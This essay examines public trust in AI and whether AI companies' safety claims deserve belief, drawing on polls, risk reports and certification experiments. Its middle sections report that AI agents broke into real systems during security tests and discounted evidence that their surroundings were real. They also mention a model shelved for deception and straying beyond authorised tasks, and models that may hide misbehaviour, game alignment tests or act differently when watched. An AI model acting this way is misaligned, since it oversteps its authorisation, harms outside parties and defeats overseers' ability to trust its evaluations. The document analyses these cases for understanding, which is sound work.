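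In the NORC survey, 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust in AI's information, as did 20% of people who never used it. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other. If new users came to trust AI as much as existing users with the same habits, the growth in use between April and November should have raised the share of trusting Americans from about 43% to 50%. NORC did not ask about trust in April, so nobody can check whether that happened. If the most trusting people started first and later users are more doubtful, use could keep growing without trust rising.

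Use may not be rising steadily either. In the Annenberg surveys, the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between early spring and summer 2026. School holidays may be part of the reason, since the fall was steepest among people under 30.

### Why people use AI that they say they distrust

One explanation is that people use AI even though they do not fully trust it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% of Americans said they use AI for research, and all but 25% said they trust it only some of the time or hardly ever, so at least 26% must have said both. This can be rational, because someone who checks the answers can benefit from a tool that is often wrong, and "only some of the time" may accurately describe when to trust it.

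Alternatively, people may trust AI only for small tasks. Quinnipiac University found that 20% of respondents had used it for medical advice and 5% for companionship, far fewer than for research. Even if AI were proven more accurate than humans at reading medical scans, 81% would want both a human and AI to read theirs. People might want this even if they trusted AI, because a second reader could catch mistakes the first missed.

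People might also trust the tool but not where its makers are taking it. The AP-NORC survey fits this explanation best, since confidence in AI's answers rose while more people expected AI to hurt society. The share who expected it to hurt them personally stayed at 26%. Gallup similarly found that Americans thought somewhat better of AI's abilities but no better of its effects.

Quinnipiac's question about who leads AI development measures distrust of developers more directly than expectations of harm to society do. Between the two polls, the share who felt unrepresented rose by ten points, the share who felt represented stayed at 5%, and the share who said they did not know enough to answer fell from 54% to 46%. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of Americans used chatbots and 59% distrusted companies on AI. At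 least 8% therefore did both, and the true figure is probably much higher.

All three explanations could be true, even of the same person. To tell them apart, researchers would need to interview the same people several times, ask how much they trust AI on particular tasks and how much they trust its developers, and record how often they check AI's answers.

| Explanation | What should happen as people use AI more |
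|---|---|
| They use what they do not trust | They keep checking its answers, and their trust does not rise |
| They trust it for small tasks only | Trust rises for tasks they have tried, but not for riskier ones |
| They trust the tool but not its makers | Trust rises even for risky tasks, while trust in developers stays flat or falls |

The two Annenberg surveys come closest to answering this question, because 1,241 people took both. They recorded how often respondents used AI and what they expected from it, but not how much they trusted its answers or its developers.

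### Who gets the blame when AI fails

A failure can make people think less of the system, the company or AI in general, depending on what they believe caused it. Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 could have had all three effects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the tests as a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

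Someone who reads this could decide that Anthropic is careless, which is a judgement of the company's ability, or that Claude is reckless, which is a judgement of the system's alignment. She might also think better of the company's integrity because it published the details. In another case, an OpenAI agent reportedly breached an Australian health-data portal in June, but the government did not find out until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). A delay like that could damage trust in a company even among people who thought the breach was an accident.

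No known poll or experiment measured whom people blame for the break-ins, or how far they trusted AI companies before and after them, though one may exist. The Annenberg interviews ended on 19 July 2026, eleven days before Anthropic's first disclosure. The AP-NORC survey ran from 29 July to 10 August, a period that includes the disclosure, so it doesn't cleanly measure opinion either before or after it.

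Later polls show plenty of concern about AI, but they cannot isolate its cause. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reported in September that nearly three in four Americans thought technology firms were doing too little to prevent harm. In an October poll covered by KTRH's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), 57% viewed AI negatively, citing risks such as hacking and job losses. But many Americans were already unhappy with companies before the break-ins. In March, 76% told Quinnipiac that businesses were not open enough about their use of AI.

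A vignette experiment could show whom people blame. Participants would all read about the same break-in, but some would read that a configuration error caused it and others that the model ignored evidence. The company would report it either at once or months later. Participants would then rate the model, its developer and a rival's model. If trust in the rival's model fell too, people would be blaming AI in general. The results would matter because companies often write the first account of their own accidents, and a configuration error sounds quick to fix, while a reckless model might cause trouble wherever anyone uses it.

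## Should the public believe a company's claim that its AI is safe?

A company's word alone is weak evidence that its AI is safe, because a company with an unsafe system would usually say the same thing. The public has more reason to believe the claim when the company publishes evidence that outsiders can examine, admits faults it could have hidden, or gives up revenue for safety. Even then, outsiders can check only part of most safety claims.

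### What a safety claim contains

Suppose the developer of the pharmacy's chatbot announces that the chatbot is safe. This claim has three parts, some much easier to check than others.

| Part of the claim | What the developer might say | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | "It gave no dangerous answers to 1,000 test questions" | The result itself, by running the test again, given the questions and access to the same model |
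| Inference from tests to use | "So it will be safe with customers" | The reasoning, if the developer publishes it |
| Completeness | "We have left out nothing important" | Very little, without access to the company's records |

A chatbot that passes every safety test can still cause harm. If it gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, a chatbot that answers 100,000 questions a day would give about 300 dangerous answers daily. This calculation assumes that customers ask the same kinds of questions as testers and that the model treats both alike, but a model may behave better when it detects a test.

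Developers of the most capable models make longer arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the company's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its main claims are:

- The models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the skills they would need to misbehave without leaving traces.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
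- Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and that would appear in many situations, is very unlikely.
- Severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations should also do little harm, though Anthropic is less sure of this.
- Safeguards would probably prevent or limit a catastrophe.

The argument covers harm that a model might do on purpose, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. It doesn't cover unintentional mistakes, so it wouldn't help the woman with the sore back judge whether a chatbot is right about ibuprofen.

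Anthropic divides the risk by type of misalignment and treats each type as a product of three quantities:

Risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities in it. These quantities also depend on each other. He notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities.

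| Can the models hide misbehaviour? | Chance that this is so | Chance of severe hidden misalignment | Chance that safeguards miss it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 95% | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Yes | 5% | 10% | 80% | 8% |

The overall chance of severe misalignment that gets past the safeguards is about 0.5%, and four-fifths of it comes from the second row. Even if a company were 95% sure of its first claim, most of the remaining risk would come from the chance that the claim was wrong. That claim is also unusually hard to test, because a model that was good at hiding things might hide that ability too.

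### What outsiders can see

Outside testers can find serious faults. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 43 times on Claude Mythos 5. In nine runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off, so ordinary users would not face these conditions. With only 43 runs, the true rate of such incidents under those conditions could be from about 11% to 35%.

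Outsiders cannot run such tests on a model that a company keeps to itself. Anthropic's report also covers "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company plans to use only internally.

Anyone can criticise reasoning that a company publishes. Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's reasoning claim by claim, and often accepted a conclusion while doubting the argument for it. Anthropic thinks, for example, that if it has missed widespread misalignment, it is still somewhat likely to limit the harm. Mowshowitz objected that a company that failed to notice the misalignment would probably have done little about it. He found it harder to judge claims based on Anthropic's experience of training models, since outsiders have no comparable experience.

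Completeness is hardest to check. The report moderately reassured Mowshowitz, but only on the assumption that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. A company can also leave things out by accident. In July, Anthropic probably told the truth as it knew it, but its list of break-ins by Claude was incomplete. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found only three of the four. Anthropic found the fourth in a set of transcripts the search had missed, which it came across while gathering material for METR, an independent research group that assesses risks from AI. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

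Secrecy is another obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason.

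### The argument from self-interest

The case against taking a company's word can be put in four steps:

1. Ordinary people cannot check whether an AI system is aligned.
2. So they have to rely on what the company tells them.
3. The company profits if they believe it.
4. So the company's word alone gives them weak grounds for belief.

Step 1 is hard to deny. The woman with the sore back can check the chatbot's answers against a leaflet, but she can't check what it would do when nobody was watching. Experts can't do much better. Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. She thinks companies' claims about this risk are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned to game the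 test during training.

Step 2 is weaker, because people can rely on the company's critics instead. If a company publishes its evidence, rival developers and academics can look for mistakes, and the public needs to know only whether they found any. Cotra argues that outside scientists would weigh safety against speed differently than companies do, since a catastrophe would hurt them too but they have much less to gain from fast progress. She works with METR, which does this kind of investigation, so she has an interest in the matter. Her argument still seems right, but it helps only with evidence that companies are willing to publish.

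Step 3 is true, but how weak the grounds are depends on how often companies would make the claim if it were false. Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and companies claim safety for 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones. Hearing the claim should then raise her confidence that the system is safe from 50% to only 54%. If companies made the claim about just 10% of unsafe systems, her confidence should rise to about 90%. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why a defender of the companies has to argue that something stops them from making false claims.

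Legal liability might give the public some reason to believe a company's safety claims. A company that misleads customers or investors can face lawsuits and fines, which should deter it from inventing test scores. Liability is a weaker check on a judgement such as "the risk is low", because the company can reply that it sincerely thought so. Courts also tend to act after the damage is done, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay.

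Reputation might also keep companies honest, since a firm that hopes to sell AI for decades has a lot to lose from a scandal. But this works best when customers soon discover the truth, and misalignment could stay hidden for years. Because distrust of a company can spread to its products, a company that finds a fault has a reason to conceal it as well as to fix it.

A company's admissions of failure are more persuasive than its claims of safety. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. The public can generally believe such an admission because a company has little reason to invent the failure. But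 an admission is poor evidence about faults the company has not admitted, and a clever company might confess to small faults to make its larger claims more credible. An admission can also go almost unnoticed in a 186-page report. The Next Web thought the missing filters were the most serious disclosure, but most news coverage led with the misalignment rating.

Finally, a developer knows its system better than anyone else does. This is a good reason to listen to it, but its claims are worth believing only if it is also honest. Its knowledge can also have large gaps, as the overlooked break-in shows.

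So the argument holds as long as the word "alone" stays in step 4. A claim backed by evidence that hostile experts have examined deserves more belief than the same claim in a press release.

### Low risk, for an uncomfortable reason

Anthropic's Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered its models as of 15 July. Three METR researchers reviewed its misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

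A misaligned model can pose a low risk because it is too weak to do catastrophic damage. People who hear that the risk is low may conclude that the model is aligned, which METR did not find. They may also expect the risk to stay low, but it could rise as models improve.

METR's agreement is less independent than it looks. METR's researchers based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call it "relatively lightweight", so they could assess Anthropic's reasoning but had to take the test results largely on trust. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

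The review provided a rare check on whether the public version was complete. The internal version contained examples that the public one lacked, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR also separated Anthropic's conclusion from the argument for it when reviewing a different risk, that AI might automate research dangerously fast. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A journalist who asked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk from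 the July models would have heard "yes" and missed the finding about the threshold.

### When safety costs money

A company's actions can be better evidence of safety than its assurances. Economists call an action a costly signal if it is expensive enough that people without the quality being signaled would seldom take it. An action therefore supports a company's safety claim if a careless company would probably not have done the same.

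Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. A company that ran alignment tests only for show would probably have released the model anyway.

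OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that its tests can stop a release, but it doesn't show that they catch every dangerous model. A company that cared only about sales might also have shelved an assistant that deceives its users and strays from its task, because that is a bad product. OpenAI may have lost little by shelving it, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anyone could see that GPT-6.1 Astra had not appeared, but outsiders had to rely largely on OpenAI for the reason.

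Other sacrifices are harder to see. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing down part of their training to improve safety. No product is visibly missing as a result, so the public has only the companies' word for it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends his company by pointing to the sacrifices it has made for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in October between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Amodei's examples include strict filters against biological weapons, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, support for a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were substantial sacrifices, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

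Some of these are better signals than others. Strict filters annoy paying customers, so a careless company would be tempted to loosen them. A gift of shares to a public benefit fund, which Amodei also cites, could improve any company's image, whether or not its models were safe.

Calvin's own list included Anthropic's huge spending on computing power and its decision to drop its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also cited a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the break-ins on the configuration error and said they were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and its published assessment also faulted the models. The letter shows how self-interest can enter a safety claim without anyone lying about the facts, since Anthropic disclosed the break-ins but gave Congress the more flattering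 explanation.

Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. He defended the change to its commitments as necessary for flexibility.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web covered it in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the commitments to pause that the company dropped in February. Within a week they counted more than 1,000 signatures from people who disagree about much else, including safety researchers and supporters of faster AI development.

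Amodei had already answered much of this charge in his October exchange with Calvin. He argued that a company can raise industry standards by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. The argument may be right, but is also convenient for a company that wants to be at the frontier. Unless Anthropic said in advance what would make it stop, the argument would justify almost any amount of racing, which is why the dropped commitments matter so much to its critics.

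The statement and the risk report can both be correct. A company could behave recklessly over the next few years even if its models were too weak to cause a catastrophe last July. The number of signatures is poor evidence about how Claude behaves, because a signer who hasn't seen Anthropic's internal work knows no more about Claude's behavior than other outsiders. It is better evidence that people with very different views find the company's conduct hard to reconcile with its warnings.

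If people react to broken safety promises as they did to broken hiring promises in Ghasemaghaei's experiment, Anthropic could lose more trust over a break-in by Claude than a company that had promised little would lose over the same break-in. This would be partly fair, since a broken promise is evidence about integrity, but it would also give companies a reason to promise nothing.

### Whom people believe, and why

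Most Americans already doubt the people who make these claims. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports a November 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 33% of US adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests, a smaller share than for any other group the survey asked about.

Younger adults are just as doubtful about individual leaders. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) covers a CNBC and Generation Lab poll that asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine tech leaders to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft came first with 35%, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI with 31%, Elon Musk with 30% and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta with 29%. Amodei got 24%, and Alex Karp of the data company Palantir came last with 19%.

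The ranking is hard to interpret. For each leader, at least 65% of respondents said they did not trust them. Since 35% said they trusted Nadella, no share is left for "don't know" answers about him. People who had never heard of Amodei may have chosen "no", which would rank him below more famous rivals whatever his record. The poll was also published the day before Anthropic's risk report, so it cannot show whether a company's candour improves its leader's rating.

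An experiment in Singapore gives a better idea of what makes people trust an AI company. In February 2024, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, had 600 people grade short descriptions of unnamed companies. The descriptions varied in five features, each with three versions, giving 243 combinations. Each participant graded 40, and the researchers treated the first 13 as practice. The table shows how many points the middle and best versions of each feature added, compared with the worst.

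| Feature | Middle version | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining how its AI works | Selective explanations: +0.87 | Full explanations: +1.82 |
| Attention to society | Foresees benefits, ignores customers' feedback: +0.69 | Foresees benefits, uses feedback: +1.52 |
| Standards it follows | National: +0.47 | International: +0.62 |
| Training data | A large amount of public data: +0.43 | A small amount designed for the task: +0.02 |
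| Conditions its AI can handle | Standard and some complex ones: +0.12 | Standard and many complex ones: +0.14 |

Full explanations were worth 13 times as much as the best technical performance. Using customers' feedback added about 0.8 points on its own. Following national standards instead of the company's own added about 0.5 points, but international standards added little more. Prissé and colleagues suggest that performance mattered so little because people assumed the technology would work well enough for their ordinary needs.

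The experiment does not show that people care more about explanations than about safety. Even the AI with the worst technical performance was described as able to do its job in standard conditions. Nobody read about a product that failed or hurt someone, which would surely have mattered more. Prissé and colleagues also recruited participants through Telegram groups, and many were probably students.

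The result about explanations is worrying for safety claims. Participants gave the company higher marks after reading one sentence saying that it provided full explanations, though they never saw an explanation. A company could presumably win some of this trust by publishing a long document that few people read, whatever was in it. This would not matter much if competent critics read the document and reported what they found, but participants had no critics to consult.

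### Disbelief is not disproof

A company's self-interest is a reason to give its safety claim little weight, but not to think the claim false. Someone who hears "our AI is safe" and concludes that it must be dangerous is assuming that companies say this more often about dangerous systems than about safe ones. That could be true if companies mostly issued reassurances after accidents. Otherwise, an assurance that is worthless as evidence should not change her opinion.

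The public could easily have misjudged Anthropic's report in either direction. People who distrust Amodei might have dismissed its claim that the risk was low, although METR's best guess was that the claim was true. An admirer might have accepted the claim and also assumed that Anthropic had made its models trustworthy, which METR found no good grounds for confidence in. Both would have relied on their opinion of the company when they needed an outside assessment of the system.

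## Whom does the public want to check AI systems?

Most people want governments and international bodies to regulate AI, and they would rather have a government or a non-governmental organisation certify it than have a company do so. Experiments suggest that people trust an AI system more when it has a certificate, but nobody seems to have tested whether a certificate raises trust in a bad system as much as in a good one.

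### Confidence to build AI, and support for regulating it

Gillespie and colleagues asked people in 47 countries how much confidence they had in five kinds of institution "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public".

| Institution | Advanced economies: moderate or high | Advanced economies: high | Emerging economies: moderate or high | Emerging economies: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
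| Universities and research institutions | 85% | 50% | 88% | 58% |
| Healthcare institutions | 78% | 41% | 80% | 47% |
| Big technology companies | 64% | 30% | 84% | 55% |
| Commercial organisations | 60% | 23% | 75% | 39% |
| National government | 58% | 26% | 65% | 39% |

Respondents had the most confidence in universities in both emerging and advanced economies. Big technology companies (the examples included Google, Meta and OpenAI) were close behind in emerging economies but trailed universities by 21 points in advanced ones. Governments came last on the broader measure, which included moderate confidence. Moderate confidence is a weak endorsement, though, and in advanced economies only universities had the high confidence of at least half the respondents.

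Governments did much better when the same survey asked who should regulate AI than they do in this table. Building a medical chatbot is a different job from deciding whether someone else's is safe, so the table is not a ranking of who should oversee AI.

| Who should regulate AI | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| Industry, government and regulators together | 71% | 17% | 12% |
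| The government, existing regulators or both | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| The industry that develops or uses AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 21% | 15% |

Respondents could agree with as many options as they liked, and most options got similar support. The answers therefore show strong support for rules but only a mild preference about who makes them. The independent regulator had the fewest supporters, but the industry had more opponents. More people were neutral about the regulator, perhaps because many countries don't have one.

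In spring 2025, the polling firm Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. On average, 54% did. Trust was highest in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%) and Malaysia (73%), and lowest in Hungary (33%), Japan (32%) and the United States (31%). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of data on AI, reproduces these results from the Ipsos AI Monitor.

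People may want officials to restrain companies even if they doubt those officials would use AI well. In Argentina and Colombia, at least half of the respondents to Gillespie and colleagues' survey had low confidence in their government to develop and use AI, but 61% of Argentinians and 66% of Colombians in the Ipsos survey trusted their government to regulate it. The surveys had different samples, so this comparison is only suggestive.

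The AI Index also reports a Pew Research Center survey from the same spring, in which 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 13 points more than in the Ipsos survey. The wording may explain part of the gap, since Pew asked about regulating "effectively", which concerns ability, and Ipsos asked about regulating "responsibly", which is closer to integrity. Differences in samples and answer options could also explain the gap.

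Pew asked about foreign regulators too. Across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own government.

Americans also seem open to international oversight. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults for the research organisation RAND. Respondents chose who should manage the most powerful AI systems: their own government, another country's, a private company, a partnership between government and business, a multinational partnership, or nobody. They preferred the two partnerships, even though they had rated American dominance in AI as very important. The partnerships may have gained support from being vague, since respondents could imagine whichever partners they liked.

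None of these surveys offered a panel of ordinary citizens as an option, so they can't show how such a panel would compare with a government or an independent tester.

### American parties and trust in scientists

Democrats and Republicans disagree less about AI than about most things, and both want more control over it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults in summer 2026 and found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. In a 2025 Civic Health and Institutions Project survey reported by Stanford HAI, 45% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans thought federal regulation would not go far enough.

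Confidence in AI itself is less stable. Between late 2024 and summer 2026, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. In between, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. Some respondents may have been judging the people in charge of AI, or the technology executives close to them, more than the technology. If so, a federal certifier might gain or lose the trust of half the country at each election, however good its tests were.

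Scientists might face the same problem. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* and found that the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. They also scored respondents on the authority they give science, which covers trust in scientific knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions and belief in the benefits of technology. Among respondents with high scores, 75% supported research involving AI, compared with 50% of those with low scores. A panel of scientists might therefore mainly reassure people who already favour AI.

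### Why people might not want universities to certify AI

A person can admire university research and still not want a university to approve her pharmacy's chatbot. When a pollster mentions universities and AI, she may think of researchers who have nothing to sell and are looking for a cancer treatment. A certifier, by contrast, has to demand a company's records, refuse to certify a popular product and check again after every update. Mayer and colleagues treat ability as specific to a domain, so a university that is good at research may not be good at inspection.

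Some evidence suggests that people trust different institutions to develop AI and to check it. Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, cite a survey of 2,000 Americans in which university researchers and the US military were the most trusted to develop AI, and the government the least. But when Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults an open-ended question about who should award a label to AI systems, 49% named the government, 37% an NGO and 5% a company. The remaining 9% gave other answers, such as an ethics committee, a consumer protection body or a citizens' association. Hardly anyone named universities, unless the researchers counted them as part of the government or as NGOs.

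In an earlier Gillespie survey, by contrast, people in five rich countries trusted universities most both to develop and to govern AI, according to Blösser and Weihrauch. But governing could mean advising on rules or sitting on a committee, which a university could do without certifying any products.

### Who should issue the certificate?

Blösser and Weihrauch ran the clearest test of how people react to different certifiers. They randomly assigned 404 British adults to read about certification by the government, an NGO, a commercial third party, or the company itself, which would declare that it met an industry standard. In every case, participants read that the certifier would test AI against the same international principles. Participants then said how much they would approve of that certifier for eight uses of AI, such as diagnosing disease from scans, allocating social housing and setting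 insurance prices.

| Certifier | Average approval (1 to 7) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 | 1.25 |
| NGO | 4.47 | 1.42 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 | 1.72 |
| The company itself | 4.17 | 1.76 |

The government scored significantly higher than the commercial third party and the company, but not significantly higher than the NGO. The researchers had chosen Britain as a hard test because the figures they consulted showed unusually low trust in government there. The preference is still modest, since a random person who read about the government would approve more than a random person who read about the company only about 61% of the time. Opinions of the two commercial options were also more divided, so some people were quite happy with them.

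Surprisingly, an outside auditor did no better than the company checking its own system. Perhaps participants assumed that the company would pay the auditor, or didn't understand the difference. Others may not mind self-certification if they can see how it works. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one person wanted a central body to issue labels so that companies could not invent their own, but others valued being able to read the certification rules and check the system against them.

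The preference for government also depended on what the AI was for. People clearly preferred government in health and public safety, but had no significant preference among the certifiers in finance or in social matters such as housing and pensions. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest this is because the British government already does most of the regulating in health and safety. If they are right, people may be applying their opinion of a familiar regulator to certifying AI, which it has not yet done.

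The experiment measured approval of the certifier, not trust in the AI. A person might think the government should certify a diagnostic system and still not want it used on her scans. No known experiment varies who pays for the certificate, though one may exist. This gap matters because the people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed stressed that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they audit.

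### What a certificate does to trust

Scharowski and colleagues first interviewed 12 people, including ten women and five students, and then surveyed the 302 Swiss adults. Survey participants chose one low-stakes use of AI (recommending music, planning a route or comparing prices) and one high-stakes use (diagnosing disease, hiring staff or approving loans). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted each system and how willing they were to use it. They then read about an existing Swiss label for digital services, which covers security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and rated the same systems again as if each had earned the label. The work is also part of Scharowski's doctoral dissertation, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

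| Rating | Without label | With label | Rise | Rise as a share of the distance to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 18% |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 | 20% |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 | 18% |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 | 16% |

The label raised every rating. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that it mattered more when the stakes were high, but low-stakes ratings started higher and had less room to rise. The last column shows that the label closed a similar share of the distance to the top of the scale in both cases. People still trusted a labelled high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one.

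The design probably exaggerates the effect. Participants rated the same systems twice, and in between they read about the label and said how important its criteria were, so they could easily guess what the researchers expected. No comparison group rated the systems twice without seeing a label. The foundation that owns the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs to the survey, although the researchers report that they designed and analysed it independently.

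*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided the before-and-after problem by randomly assigning people to see a system with or without a label. In all three experiments, some or all participants imagined applying for a job through an AI system called MyJob. The table shows how much a label raised cognitive trust (here, in the system's ability) and affective trust (in its benevolence and integrity) on a seven-point scale.

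| Experiment | Participants | Label | Cognitive trust | Affective trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, hiring | 128 | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 |
| Second, hiring | 232 | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 |
| Second, hiring | 232 | Lists seven requirements | +2.63 | +1.97 |
| Third, low stakes | 846 | Lists seven requirements | +0.77 | +0.99 |
| Third, high stakes | 846 | Lists seven requirements | +0.81 | +0.87 |

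The third experiment gives the most reliable figures. It used a sample chosen to match the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, whereas most participants in the first two were acquaintances and social media users living in Germany. The more detailed label raised cognitive trust less than a third as much as it did in the second experiment. Even this may be too high, because people who saw no label read that the system "has not received a certification label", a notice that real products rarely carry and that could sound like a warning.

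Stakes made no detectable difference in the third experiment. High-stakes participants read about AI that screened applicants for jobs or university places, while low-stakes participants read about AI that recommended songs or television series. The data don't rule out that high stakes increased or decreased the label's effect on cognitive trust by about a third of a point. This is better evidence than the Swiss comparison, but the stakes were imaginary. Participants rated the consequences of the job system at only 4.3 out of 7, and someone who needed the job might have looked harder at the label or ignored it.

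The label raised belief in the system's good intentions about as much as belief in its ability, making people more inclined to agree with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being". In the Amanda experiment, people doubted the system's good intentions when its developer had a bad reputation, so a certificate might repair some of the damage that a distrusted company does to its product. De Almeida and colleagues did not test this, because they told participants nothing about MyJob's developer.

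They also used only one issuer, a foundation that specialises in assessing AI. The British study of certifiers varied the issuer but did not measure trust in the AI. Researchers would have to combine the two designs to find out whether a government's label raises trust in a system more than the same label from the system's developer.

### Good systems and bad ones

A useful certificate would raise trust only in systems that deserve it. None of these experiments can show whether certificates do this, because none varied how well the system worked. Participants read about the systems without using them, so they could not have noticed if a labelled system worked badly.

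Some people in the Swiss interviews worried that a label with no information about accuracy could lead to "blind trust". The label in that study mostly covered how a service handles data and treats users, so a hiring system could keep applications secure and still reject the best candidates. Only two of the 12 interviewees thought the label's "fair user interaction" criterion meant what they had expected.

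Labels may raise trust most in the systems that look least trustworthy. *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, a 2025 paper on certificates for automated financial advice, describes earlier research that proposed a "trust tipping point", below which a label can raise trust and beyond which a system already seems trustworthy enough that a label adds nothing. The paper also cites two studies, one of them about AI certification, in which labels had no effect on trust.

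Labels can also hurt systems that don't have them. De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. An unlabelled system might have failed its audit, or its developer might never have asked for one, and customers can't tell which. A small developer with an excellent chatbot but no money for an audit could therefore be trusted less than a labelled rival with a worse one.

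Researchers could test this with the pharmacy chatbot. They could build two versions, one usually right about drug interactions and one often wrong, and show a certificate to half the users of each. Everyone would ask ten questions and compare the answers with the leaflet in the box. If users of the bad version noticed its mistakes but trusted it more when it had a certificate, the certificate would be doing harm. Scharowski argues in his dissertation that people should trust a system only as much as it deserves, and should distrust a bad one.

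### Opinions of bodies that few people know

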